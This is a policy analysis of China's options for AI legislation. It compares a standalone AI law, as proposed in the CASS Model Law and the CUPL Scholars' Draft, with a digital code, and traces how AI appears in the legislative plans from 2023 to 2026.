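# Should China Enact a Standalone AI Law or a Digital Code?

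## How China makes laws, and what its legislative plans say about AI

China has many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) but no single national AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued most of the binding rules, usually for one technology at a time, first recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then chatbots. Older statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information also apply. In 2023 the Chinese government announced that it was preparing a draft AI Law, but more than three years later it has not published one. Chinese legal scholars have written their own drafts, and they disagree about what form a national law should take and whether the country needs one soon.

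A standalone AI law would be one national statute devoted to AI. A digital code (数字法典) would bring the law on data, platforms and AI together under common general provisions, much as the Civil Code did for contracts, property and family matters. Small-incision legislation (小切口), the state's main approach so far, consists of narrow rules that each address one technology, use or risk.

This dispute has practical consequences because the rank of a Chinese rule determines what the rule can do.

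### The ranks of Chinese law

Statutes (法律) rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC), a legislature of nearly 2,900 delegates that meets once a year, passes the most fundamental ones. Its Standing Committee (NPCSC), which meets roughly every two months, passes the rest. China had 308 statutes in force in March 2026, according to the NPCSC's annual work report, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026).

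The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which must conform to the statutes. There are more than 600 of them. Departmental rules (部门规章), issued by ministries and regulators such as the CAC, rank below these regulations, as do the local regulations passed by provincial and city congresses. If a local regulation and a departmental rule conflict, neither automatically prevails. The State Council decides which applies, but it must refer the case to the NPCSC if it favours the departmental rule. Technical standards are not part of this hierarchy. A few are mandatory and most are recommendations, but companies have reason to follow even the recommended ones when a regulator uses them to judge a product.

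Most of China's AI-specific rules are departmental rules, whose rank limits what they can do. A ministry cannot reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council measure. It cannot create a new licence. Where no higher law covers a matter, it can punish a violation only with a warning, public criticism or a fine below a ceiling that the State Council sets. One of the scholars' drafts proposes requiring developers to get a permit before they begin certain AI activities, which would need a basis in higher-ranking law. That basis could be an AI law, an administrative regulation or an amendment to an existing statute.

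### What a place in a legislative plan is worth

Most bills begin in a ministry. The Ministry of Justice coordinates the government's drafting, and the State Council then submits the bill to the NPCSC. The legislature's own committees lead the drafting of the others, and they produced 15 of the 40 bills, interpretations and decisions that the NPCSC considered in the year to March 2026.

A new statute normally needs three readings, and all six that the NPCSC passed in that year had three, but the pace varies a lot. A law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors had its first reading in October 2025 and passed in November 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of the session records that a law against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August 2026, and it passed on 6 November. So a bill can become law within a few months of reaching the legislature. It is harder to tell from outside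 how close a bill is to a first reading, and legislative plans are the main public evidence on that.

The NPCSC has adopted a five-year plan every term since 1993 and an annual plan every year since 2008. The current five-year plan runs to 2028 and required approval from the Communist Party's central leadership. NPC Observer (2023), a website that tracks the legislature, describes the plan's three categories as being in descending order of priority, or of readiness. Category I lists 79 bills that the NPCSC plans to consider during the term. Category II lists 51 that it will consider when conditions allow, and Category III lists about a dozen topics that need more study.

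The annual plans rank bills more finely. The NPCSC's plan has three tiers. The top tier contains bills that have already had a reading, and the second contains bills due for a first reading that year. The lowest contains preparatory items (预备审议项目), which the responsible bodies should research and draft, with no fixed date for deliberation. The State Council's annual plan has two lists. The first covers bills the State Council will submit to the NPCSC, with a drafting body named for each. The second covers bills it is only preparing to submit, with no drafter named.

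Listing a bill as a preparatory item, the lowest category in a legislative plan, is little sign that it will pass soon. The Telecommunications Law is a preparatory item in both the NPCSC's and the State Council's plans for 2026, and ministries have worked on it since the 1990s. But preparatory bills can still move forward within the year. The NPCSC made its revision of the Lawyers Law a preparatory item for 2026, then took up the bill in August. An early sign was that the State Council had put the same bill on its firm list and named the Ministry of Justice as drafter. The NPCSC can also take up bills that neither body has listed. In November it received and adopted amendments to 15 laws in a single session, and the first of these, the Emergency Response Law, was on neither list.

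### The AI entry, year by year

Secondary accounts disagree about what happened to the AI Law in these plans. A guide from the legal directory Chambers says lawmaking has "pivoted" from a standalone law. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from another directory, Legal 500, notes that the NPC included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 plans, and concludes that a dedicated law remains under consideration. Both accounts could be good-faith readings of the plans' wording.

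| Date | Document | What it provides on AI | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, New Generation AI Development Plan | An initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025, a fuller one by 2030 | Policy goal |
| June 2023 | State Council annual plan | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law | Named bill, no date |
| September 2023 | NPCSC five-year plan | The healthy development of AI, as a field that may need new laws | Topic |
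| May 2024 | State Council annual plan | Prepare to submit a draft AI Law | Named bill, no date |
| May 2025 | State Council annual plan | Advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI | Topic |
| May 2025 | NPCSC annual plan | Legislative projects on the healthy development of AI | Topic, preparatory |
| May 2026 | State Council annual plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | Topic, in the preface |
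| May 2026 | NPCSC annual plan | Research and draft projects on the healthy development of AI | Topic, preparatory |

The 2017 document is an industrial strategy, best known for its goal of making China a global centre for AI innovation by 2030, which Ding (2025) recounts in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*. Its legal targets were a "system" of laws and norms, and either a single AI statute or a set of separate rules would satisfy them.

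The first mention of an actual bill came on 6 June 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) reports that the State Council was preparing a draft AI Law for submission, whereas it planned to submit a revised Anti-Money Laundering Law. The difference in wording turned out to matter, as the NPCSC passed the money-laundering revision in November 2024 and the AI Law has yet to appear. Foreign readers still noticed the announcement, which came a few months after ChatGPT's release. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion hosted at Stanford University, remarked that the State Council had made it "quietly".

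The NPCSC's plans never went as far toward an AI Law as the State Council's. Its five-year plan of September 2023 does not include an AI Law among its 130 numbered bills and refers only in general terms to the healthy development of AI.

In 2025, the State Council stopped listing a "draft AI Law" and referred instead to legislative work on AI. This was a smaller loss than it sounds, because the old entry had been on the lower of the two lists, with no date and no drafter. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That is true, but it understates the change, because replacing a named statute with a subject area gives the government room to choose some other instrument, or several.

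The handling of delegates' bills is further evidence against the view that Beijing had dropped the law. A provincial delegation or a group of at least 30 delegates can propose legislation at the NPC's yearly meeting. These bills almost never go to a vote, but a special committee asks the relevant ministries for their views and writes a report. AI was already among the topics of such bills in 2023, and at the 2025 meeting five of the 268 legislative bills were for an AI law, under slightly different titles. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) notes that the official newspaper Legal Daily reported on the proposals on its front page in June 2025.

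The NPCSC's March 2026 work report sorts all of these bills by outcome and lists "enacting an AI Law" among 50 projects already in a legislative plan. The legislature's staff therefore still counted the law as planned. The listing may mean little more than that, because the title came from the delegates and the category is broad enough to include topics in a plan's lowest tier. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* reviewed the committees' reports and found no meaningful news on the AI Law.

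### The 2026 plans

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) both published their 2026 plans on 11 May. The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for first review, none of them about AI. Its preparatory section names 22 bills, then adds a few subjects whose bills do not yet have titles. The healthy development of AI is one of these subjects, along with taxation, online abuse and support for agriculture. The responsible bodies are to press on with research and drafting, and the NPCSC will schedule deliberation as circumstances allow.

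The State Council used more supportive language, promising in its preface to speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. It also promised better legislation on important uses of AI and on the things AI depends on, including data, computing power, algorithms and intellectual property. But the full translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 bills for submission that year, 28 more in preparation and 24 administrative regulations to write or revise, and none of them is an AI bill or an AI regulation. The closest item is a revision of the general rules for internet information services, which the CAC is drafting with two ministries. A closing section allows for unnamed projects that are urgently needed to develop "new productive forces", a Party term for growth driven by advanced technology.

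The State Council added "speed up" and "comprehensive" to its 2025 wording but, unlike in 2023, still did not name a bill.

"Comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) most naturally describes a standalone AI law, but it could also mean an AI part within a digital code or, less naturally, an administrative regulation, which the State Council could issue without the NPCSC. The drafters of the plan had a more exact term available, since two earlier plans used "draft AI Law". The plans don't show whether the government has yet to decide on the form or has decided and prefers not to commit itself in public.

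Officials' statements during the year do not settle the question either, although they grew more definite. In March the NPCSC promised to strengthen research on AI legislation. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, told reporters that China would accelerate this research in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). Both promises were about research, and the NPCSC's was close to the one it had made a year earlier, when it grouped AI with the digital economy and big data, as China Daily reported.

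By late May her deputy, Wu Zeng, was using the new State Council plan's term, "comprehensive" legislation. Wu also credited small-incision lawmaking with letting the government respond quickly, according to the state broadcaster's reporter 冀成海 (2026) in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The ministry evidently sees no contradiction between a comprehensive law and narrow ones.

The strongest reported commitment to an AI law comes from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. After its press conference on 31 July, at least two outlets ran headlines saying it would speed up the "AI Law". The headlines are weak evidence, because the report under one of them, IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), quotes the agency's spokesman on monitoring and controlling AI risks but includes nothing more about a law.

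On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made a firmer statement, promising faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation that would supply the main pillars of a system of AI laws and regulations. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports the remarks and adds that China still has no unified national statute on AI. Wang spoke separately of completing legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. That description fits a general AI statute with narrower laws around it better than a digital code, which would combine data and AI in one text. However, this is an inference from two sentences at a press conference, and Wang named no bill, drafter or date.

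Judging by its agenda, the legislature seems in no hurry to pass an AI law. Xinhua's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026) gives the full agenda for the NPCSC's session of 2 to 6 November, and the only AI item was an international agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The NPCSC ratified it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of the closing meeting. AI did enter national legislation indirectly in August, through a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that included a chapter on autonomous vehicles. As of early December 2026, neither the State Council nor the NPCSC has released a draft AI law. The newest text in circulation is another academic proposal, from Zhejiang University, which Caixin covered in October.

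The next significant update should come from the legislative plans for 2027. The NPCSC approved its 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, revised it in April and published it in May. If it keeps to that timetable, outsiders will learn in spring 2027 whether AI has moved up to the list of bills for first review.

### Forecasts from abroad

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, said he expected a comprehensive AI law in the years ahead. It has not come, but he gave no date, and the State Council's wording in 2026 is closer to his forecast than its wording in 2025 was. In late 2025, some commentators took the missing title to mean that Beijing had abandoned the project. That was reasonable at the time, but the plans of May 2026 promise to speed up work on a general law, which a government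 that had given up on one would not usually do.

Of the three judgements, Trivium's from May 2025, that the law had no timeline, has held up best, though it also claimed the least. The State Council has now strengthened its promises on AI legislation, but it has not put a bill on its list or named a ministry beside one, both of which it did for the Lawyers Law before that law's first reading.

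## The case for a standalone AI Law: two drafts by scholars

With no official text available, legal scholars wrote their own. In August 2023, a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released the Model Law, and has revised it several times since. In March 2024, a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) released the Scholars' Draft. The two texts show in detail what a standalone AI law might contain, and their authors have argued at length for having one.

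Neither draft has official status, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, marks the second as not enacted. The drafters are well connected, though. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that government advisers on AI legislation helped write the second version of the Model Law. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported in March 2024 that the scholars who wrote the Scholars' Draft all had lawmaking experience, and that two or three scholars' drafts usually precede an important law.

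It is uncertain how much of such a draft would survive into law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, credit experts with a substantial role in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. But Graham Webster, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum on the Model Law held by Stanford's DigiChina, recalled that a government office had asked CASS scholars for a privacy bill, which they produced in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that finally passed.

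### Why the drafters want a statute

In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium published that May in Beihang University's social science journal, Zhou Hui and six of the seven scholars who wrote the Scholars' Draft set out their reasons. Zhou's main complaint was the low rank of the existing rules, which limits what they cover and what regulators can do under them. Han Xuzhi, who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, gave the example of the CAC, whose remit is the internet, so its rules deal with AI services and leave out products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. For serious violations, both drafts also allow fines of up to 50 million yuan, or 4 to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover, which no ministry could impose on its own authority.

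A second complaint is that too many agencies regulate AI, a problem Chinese lawyers call "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水). Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry and another co-author of the Scholars' Draft, reported that companies struggle to tell how evaluations of large models relate to ethics reviews, and that the two partly overlap. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) also lists uncertainty over who regulates AI as one of five faults in China's current AI legislation.

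Only the Model Law tries to put one regulator in charge of AI. Article 12 of its first version creates a National AI Office, while Articles 58 and 59 of the Scholars' Draft set up a coordinating mechanism and let each ministry go on supervising AI in its own field. At the DigiChina forum, Mingli Shi doubted that a new office would be enough, because the privacy law already requires the CAC to coordinate, yet enforcement is still scattered among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others. A new office would need its own powers to investigate and punish, and the existing bodies would have to give up some of theirs. A statute could give one office these powers, as the Model Law does, but the Model Law does little to take powers from the existing bodies, since Article 12 only requires other departments to cooperate.

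The drafters' best argument is that companies need some things ministries cannot grant. Cheng found that Chinese developers mostly train their models on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright keeps them from using high-quality Chinese material, such as the academic database CNKI. Letting developers use that material without permission would take rights away from its owners, which a ministry cannot do on its own. A ministry also cannot promise a company lighter criminal penalties.

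This is a strong case for a statute, but not necessarily for an AI law. The legislature could, for instance, add an exception for training data to the Copyright Law. Replying to a version of this point, Han argued that splitting the subject into laws on data, algorithms and computing power would defeat the purpose of an AI law, which is to regulate how whole products and services are made, supplied and used. His argument is persuasive for safety duties, which attach to a finished product, but less so for copyright.

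The drafters also didn't expect one law to cover everything. Cheng wanted provisions to be "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细). Zheng Zhifeng, another member of the group, wanted the law to set down what people already agree on and leave unsettled questions, such as property rights in data, to later statutes. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of predictability, because a company cares most about which category its product falls into, and both drafts leave a regulator to set that boundary later.

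### The Model Law

The Model Law regulates AI through a "negative list" of products and services that need a permit. The article numbers below come from DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation of the first version.

Under Article 23, the national AI authority writes the list and updates it periodically. It weighs how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered or misused it. Under Article 24, a company needs a permit before it develops or offers anything on the list. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must have specialist staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The authority has ten working days for a first check. If the papers are complete, it must decide within 45 days of accepting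 the application, but it can extend this deadline by ten days. A company must apply again if an upgrade, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk.

Services off the list need no permission, but Article 44 requires their providers to file basic information, including a safety self-assessment, with a regulator within ten working days of launch. All providers must also manage risks throughout the product's life and carry out an audit at least every two years. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, must set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

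Two of the five contributors to the DigiChina forum pointed out that the success of this design depended on a list nobody had seen. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, said the draft was unclear about how regulators would choose what to put on the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the industry it was meant to spare. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, expected problems where the filings and assessments required by the draft overlapped with those required by data protection law. Qiheng Chen objected that the draft treated open-source models like any others, even though their developers may lack the money for continuing compliance work.

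The drafters dealt with Chen's objection first. Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024, and Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presents open source and intellectual property as the main additions. According to Zhou Hui, people who offer AI free and open source can have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. Services off the negative list now have to file only if they have more than a certain number of users. Companies that only do research and development don't have to file, though research on anything on the negative list still needs a permit.

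Version 2.0 also offers more in return for the duties. It includes tax credits for spending on AI safety, special rules for using copyrighted works and personal information in training, and AI special zones, which are cities with more freedom to set their own AI policy. It keeps the single national authority and adds a committee of ethics experts under it. The list is still vague, and Zhou defended the mechanism at length in the symposium without naming one product that would be on it. Article 73 of the first version requires the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. That would give companies some warning, but it doesn't ensure that legislators see the list before they vote.

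Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025, according to the Legal Daily reporter 杨幸芳 (2025) in *智能向善的新解法*. As Zhou, Cao and colleagues summarise it in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, this version keeps the negative list and adds whistleblower protection, rights for end users and a "safe harbour" that shields providers of generative AI from some liability. It also calls for periodic checks on whether laws and policies still fit the technology.

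### The Scholars' Draft

The Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles and no negative list. It puts industrial support near the front, in a chapter of 18 articles. The state would give small companies access to public computing power, open more government data, encourage insurance for AI products and offer tax credits to companies running key projects.

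Article 24 in that chapter would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose or function, doesn't interfere with its normal use, and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously. This requirement could be the hardest to meet for a model trained on billions of pages, and the article includes no instructions for meeting it.

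The heavier duties fall on critical AI, which Article 50 defines by three main tests:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use

The draft gives no numbers for the third test. It requires no permit for critical AI, but a provider must register within seven working days after regulators notify it that its system qualifies. Developers and providers must then set up a security unit, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year, disclose the risks they find and keep an emergency plan.

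The proposal also regulates ordinary AI, although Cheng told Global Times that it focuses only on regulating critical AI. Article 42 requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product and to keep the record for three years. Other articles require logs, incident reports and labels on AI output.

A separate chapter gives people rights against AI providers. They can demand an explanation of any decision that significantly affects them. If AI alone made the decision, they can reject it and have it made again with a human involved. Employers may not dismiss or punish workers on the basis of AI alone. A further chapter covers nine special uses, including courts, news, medicine, self-driving cars, social credit and general-purpose AI. Courts and government offices can use AI output only as a reference. Developers of general-purpose AI must use value alignment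 and similar techniques to make it safe, and must report their safety assessments.

Under Article 93, a company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with investigators, corrects its mistakes and accepts punishment may have its administrative penalty reduced or cancelled. Criminal penalties can be reduced in a similar way if a developer or provider admits guilt. Article 93 does not reduce compensation for victims. Article 69 of the Model Law's first version has a comparable rule, which also lets prosecutors drop a case.

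Article 95 exempts scientific research, personal or family use, and free open-source AI from the law. Han explained that duties such as risk assessment would burden university laboratories, and that people who release open-source models can hardly control what others do with them. But the open-source exemption is very wide, because the draft does not define "free and open-source" and makes no exception for critical AI. A developer could avoid every duty in the law by releasing even the country's most powerful foundation model as free open-source AI. The Model Law's conditional relief is the safer design.

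### A hospital diagnostic system under both drafts

Suppose a company builds software that reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis, and sells it to a hospital. The software would almost certainly be critical AI under the Scholars' Draft because it affects patients' lives, but whether it would be on the Model Law's negative list is unknown.

| Stage | Model Law, on the negative list | Model Law, off the list | Scholars' Draft, as critical AI |
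|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Permit from the national authority | No application | No application under this law |
| Before sale | Permit, safety testing and technical documents | Safety testing | Risk assessment |
| After sale | Audit every two years, new permit if the risk changes | Audit every two years, filing (from version 2.0, only above a user threshold) | Registration after official notice, risk assessment every year |
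| Doctor's role | Humans must be able to step in at any time | No specific rule | AI output is only a reference |
| Harm to a patient | Company liable if it broke its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault | Same | Company liable unless it proves it was not at fault |

The drafts differ most in what a company must do before it begins development. If the software is on the negative list, the company must get permission first, when it may not yet know what the product will do. A foreign manufacturer's Chinese subsidiary would also need a Chinese citizen in charge. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could start work at once, though Article 72 requires anyone using AI in medical services to hold the licences other laws require.

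Once the software is in use, the Scholars' Draft is in some ways stricter than the Model Law. Under the Scholars' Draft, a patient who sues over a missed tumour does not have to show that the company broke a specific duty, but Article 66 of the Model Law, in DigiChina's translation, seems to require a breach. The Scholars' Draft also lets the patient ask for an explanation directly. The Model Law's first version gives that right to "users", defined as those who use the AI, which in a hospital may mean the doctors. If regulators apply the same definition to version 2.0's filing threshold, software that reads scans for 50,000 patients might have only a few dozen users and never need to file.

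If the company released the software free and open source, the Scholars' Draft would no longer apply to the software, even when used in a hospital.

### Is one draft cautious and the other pro-development?

Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft flexible and friendly to innovation. All five are listed among the 30 creators of version 3.0 of the Model Law, so they are not criticising a rival's draft. But they also describe the move from version 1.0 to 2.0 as a turn toward incentives for innovation, which weakens the contrast.

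Zhou Hui argues that the negative list lightens the burden on companies. If the law sorted all AI into risk levels with unclear boundaries, he says, every company would have to work out which level applied to it and prepare for the worst case. With a list, most companies would know that they need no permit. This only works if the list is short and specific, which the draft does not guarantee.

Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, also held different views. Zhang quoted the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Yang called safety the precondition for long-term development and wanted to prevent the use of AI for social scoring or for monitoring emotions at work and school, neither of which the Scholars' Draft bans outright.

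The drafts have also grown more alike. Version 3.0's user rights and safe harbour both have counterparts in the Scholars' Draft from a year earlier. The drafts still differ for anything on the negative list, where a company must wait for permission, but a company offering an ordinary chatbot off the list would have to do broadly similar work under either draft.

### The objection to lists of risks

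Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, made a more basic criticism in June 2026. *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (Sun, 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, supports an AI law but argues against starting it from a list of risks. Sun writes that people tend to imagine bias, job losses, privacy leaks and runaway superintelligence arriving together, which is less likely than any one of them happening, and that a law written out of that fear would regulate too much.

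Sun proposes a legal test of whether a system's capability, its understanding and judgement, and the task people give it match. Danger arises when a system is highly capable but has poor judgement. An autonomous model that cannot explain its decisions may do little harm in a video game but a lot in a hospital, where a more limited system that explains its reasoning and has clear boundaries could be acceptable. Sun wants medical AI to meet a required standard for both capability and judgement. A diagnostic system should find the lesion, explain its finding, and still work on patients from other hospitals.

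Sun is criticizing the EU's AI Act, not either Chinese draft, but the criticism also fits the negative list fairly well, since a product is either on the list or not. It fits the Scholars' Draft less well, because that draft already takes into account a model's capability as well as its use, and Article 61 directs regulators to adjust their categories as the technology changes.

Sun's alternative requires measuring a system's judgement, which is difficult. Sun concedes that scholars cannot yet say when a system has enough judgement, and proposes to infer it from observable performance. Regulators could test finished diagnostic software this way, but a company deciding whether to build it could not know the result in advance. Zhou's list is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

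## The case for a digital code covering data, platforms and AI

The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft both put AI in its own statute. A digital code would make more sense if AI were too closely tied to data and platforms to regulate separately.

A digital code is a much less developed idea than a standalone AI law. It has no well-known draft, and the most direct discussion by a Chinese scholar seems to be about Russia. *数字化治理的法律规制与法典化* (2024), by Liu Hongyan of CASS and Yulia Kharitonova of Moscow State University, describes a Russian effort to codify digital law, including data ownership, platform liability and AI governance. The code would cover AI, so Russia would not need a separate AI statute. Liu and Kharitonova call the move toward codification irreversible, but it is slow, and China does not yet have a finished Russian code to study. According to РАПСИ's *Работа над Цифровым кодексом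 должна быть завершена до конца 2030 года* (2026), Viktor Vaipan, a Moscow State University professor, told a legal forum in June that work on the code should finish by the end of 2030.

Chinese scholars have made arguments that could support a code. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (2018), Ma Changshan of the East China University of Political Science and Law called for an "integrated" legal system because online and offline life were merging and algorithms were shaping both. A code could provide that, but so could better-coordinated separate statutes. *从部门立法到领域立法*, an article on lawmaking in the digital age, addresses the form of legislation more directly. It argues that making law one branch at a time, such as civil, criminal or administrative, fragments the rules on digital risks, and that China should legislate by field instead. This argument supports a digital code if the field is digital technology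 as a whole, but an AI law if the field is AI.

### Why China is writing codes

Codification means reworking the existing statutes in one field into a single systematic code. The drafters remove contradictions, fill gaps and move shared rules into a general part.

China first combined separate laws into a code with the Civil Code, which the NPC passed in May 2020. It replaced nine statutes, including those on contracts, property, marriage and torts. Legislators had passed most of these over several decades, and they finished the code's general part in 2017. Liu Fengjing notes in *法典编纂的过程管理及程序化转型* (2025) that legislators had no special procedure for codification and relied on good management and political backing. Liu expects later codes to face some of the same problems, including enormous texts, frequent delays and public consultations that change little.

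In November 2020 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party conference to draw on the Civil Code and promote codes in other fields that were ready, as Zhou Guangquan recounts in *法典化时代的刑法典修订*. The NPCSC's plan for 2021 named the environment, education and administrative law as candidates for study, but not digital law. *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview in Legal Daily, quotes the AI passages in the 2026 plans, which do not mention a code.

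In March 2026 the NPC adopted the Ecological and Environmental Code. *生态环境法典的原创性意义与世界贡献* (Hu Wei, People's Daily, 2026) describes it as "moderate codification" (适度法典化). The code absorbed the main pollution statutes but left separate laws in force on subjects such as forests and wetlands.

This precedent helps the case for a digital code, because the NPC went ahead with an environmental code even though scholars had doubted that environmental law was ready too. *生态环境法典编纂的《会典》模式探讨* argued that the field was too immature for a newly created code. It proposed following the Collected Statutes of the Ming dynasty, which gathered existing rules under a clear outline, kept older rules beside newer ones and left room for additions.

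But there was far more environmental law to codify. China's first environmental protection law dates from 1979, whereas the Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 and the main laws on data security and personal information from 2021. There is hardly any statutory law on AI, so the drafters of a digital code would have to write most of that part from scratch, as was done for the two AI drafts.

### Two kinds of code

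AI's place in a digital code would depend on the kind of code China chose. While China was still preparing its Civil Code, Xue Jun described two kinds in *中国民法典编纂*: a large, detailed code that takes in existing statutes, the relevant parts of regulations and even judicial interpretations, and one that states only basic rules and leaves the details to special statutes. Xue preferred a code that gathered and restated existing law, and warned against breaking up a working legal framework to make the system neater.

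A digital code that absorbed existing statutes would replace the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and perhaps the one on e-commerce. AI would probably get its own part, containing something like the Model Law's permits or the Scholars' Draft's duties for critical AI. China would then not need a standalone AI law. However, the NPC would have to either settle the AI rules before passing the code or leave them out and add them later.

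A code of general rules would leave those statutes in force. It could define terms such as "algorithm" and "provider" once, divide the work among regulators and set common principles of liability. China could then pass an AI law as one of several special statutes, alongside the privacy law. It therefore has to choose between a code and an AI law only if the code would absorb the special statutes.

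AI might not get its own part even in a detailed digital code. In *論行政法典對數字政府建設的回應*, Ma Yanxin considers how a future administrative code should deal with digital government, which raises a similar problem. Ma concludes that digital government touches too many areas of administration to have its own part, and that the code should instead put automated decisions with the rules on administrative acts, public data with those on public property, and so on. If drafters treated AI this way, a company would have to search the whole digital code for its duties.

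### How data, platform and AI law overlap

The best argument for a digital code is that regulators already have to deal with data, algorithms and platforms together. The Procuratorate Daily article *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026) describes a company that supplied training data for generative AI. In September 2025 police found that the company had broken data law by processing faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required privacy assessment, and punished it.

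In April 2026 another company drew wide attention for turning a departed employee into an AI avatar that kept working. Wu Xuan, a law scholar at Shanghai Normal University, told 钟 that a worker's voice, face and recognisable way of speaking are personal information, so the company needed consent. Wu has also found that privacy and intellectual property rights often cover the same training data. For instance, a developer that buys the copyright in a recorded interview may still need permission from the person speaking.

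Xia Wei argues in *解法典时代的立法模式变革与反思* (2024) that China's growing number of special laws has produced a bloated system with competing rules, without making the law much more effective. Adding more narrow statutes could worsen these problems. Xia wants legislators to organise law by field and combine civil, administrative and criminal rules in each. A digital code could do this on a large scale, with one set of definitions and one scale of penalties.

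### A platform that charges customers different prices

Suppose a travel platform uses people's booking histories to predict how much they will pay. It charges a regular customer 900 yuan for a hotel room and a new customer 700 yuan for the same room on the same night. Chinese consumers call this "using big data to fleece regulars" (大数据杀熟), and at least five legal texts could apply.

| Text | Rule | Main limit |
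|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions must be transparent and fair, with no unreasonable differences in price | Does not define "unreasonable" |
| E-Commerce Law, Article 18 | Search results based on personal traits must come with an option that ignores them | Covers which results people see, not the price of a room |
| Anti-Monopoly Law, Article 22 | No unjustified price differences between customers in the same position | Applies only to dominant companies |
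| State Council regulations on consumer rights (2024), Article 9 | No different prices on the same terms without the customer's knowledge | Disclosure may be enough to comply |
| CAC rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), Article 21 | No unreasonable price differences based on preferences or buying habits | Departmental rules, with limited penalties of their own |

The CAC leads on personal information, while the market regulator handles competition, e-commerce and most consumer complaints. The maximum fines differ widely between laws. A serious breach of the privacy law can bring a fine of 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover, and a dominant company that breaks the Anti-Monopoly Law can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual sales. The E-Commerce Law caps fines for breaking its rule on search results at 500,000 yuan.

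The platform might reply that the 200 yuan was a discount for new customers. Competition guidelines from 2021 accept such discounts as a justification if they are offered for a reasonable time. The privacy law has no equivalent list of justifications, so the platform's lawyers would have to argue the point again under a different test.

An overcharged customer can still win in court under current law. In 2021 a court in Shaoxing ordered the travel site Ctrip to pay a customer three times the amount it had overcharged her for a hotel room, which had cost her more than twice the hotel's own price. The court treated the overcharge as consumer fraud, so it did not need a special law on algorithms.

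A code that absorbed the existing statutes could put the main rule in one article. That article would define an unreasonable price difference, list acceptable reasons for charging different prices (including discounts for new customers), name a lead regulator, and set a single range of fines. The part on platforms could add duties for the largest companies, and the part on AI could require them to test their pricing models and keep records. The regular customer would then know where to complain, and the platform would have one test to meet.

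The code would not remove every overlap, though. The Anti-Monopoly Law applies to cement makers as well as travel sites, so its rule on pricing would probably stay in that law. A code of general rules would change even less, because all five texts could remain, with a shared definition of what is unreasonable.

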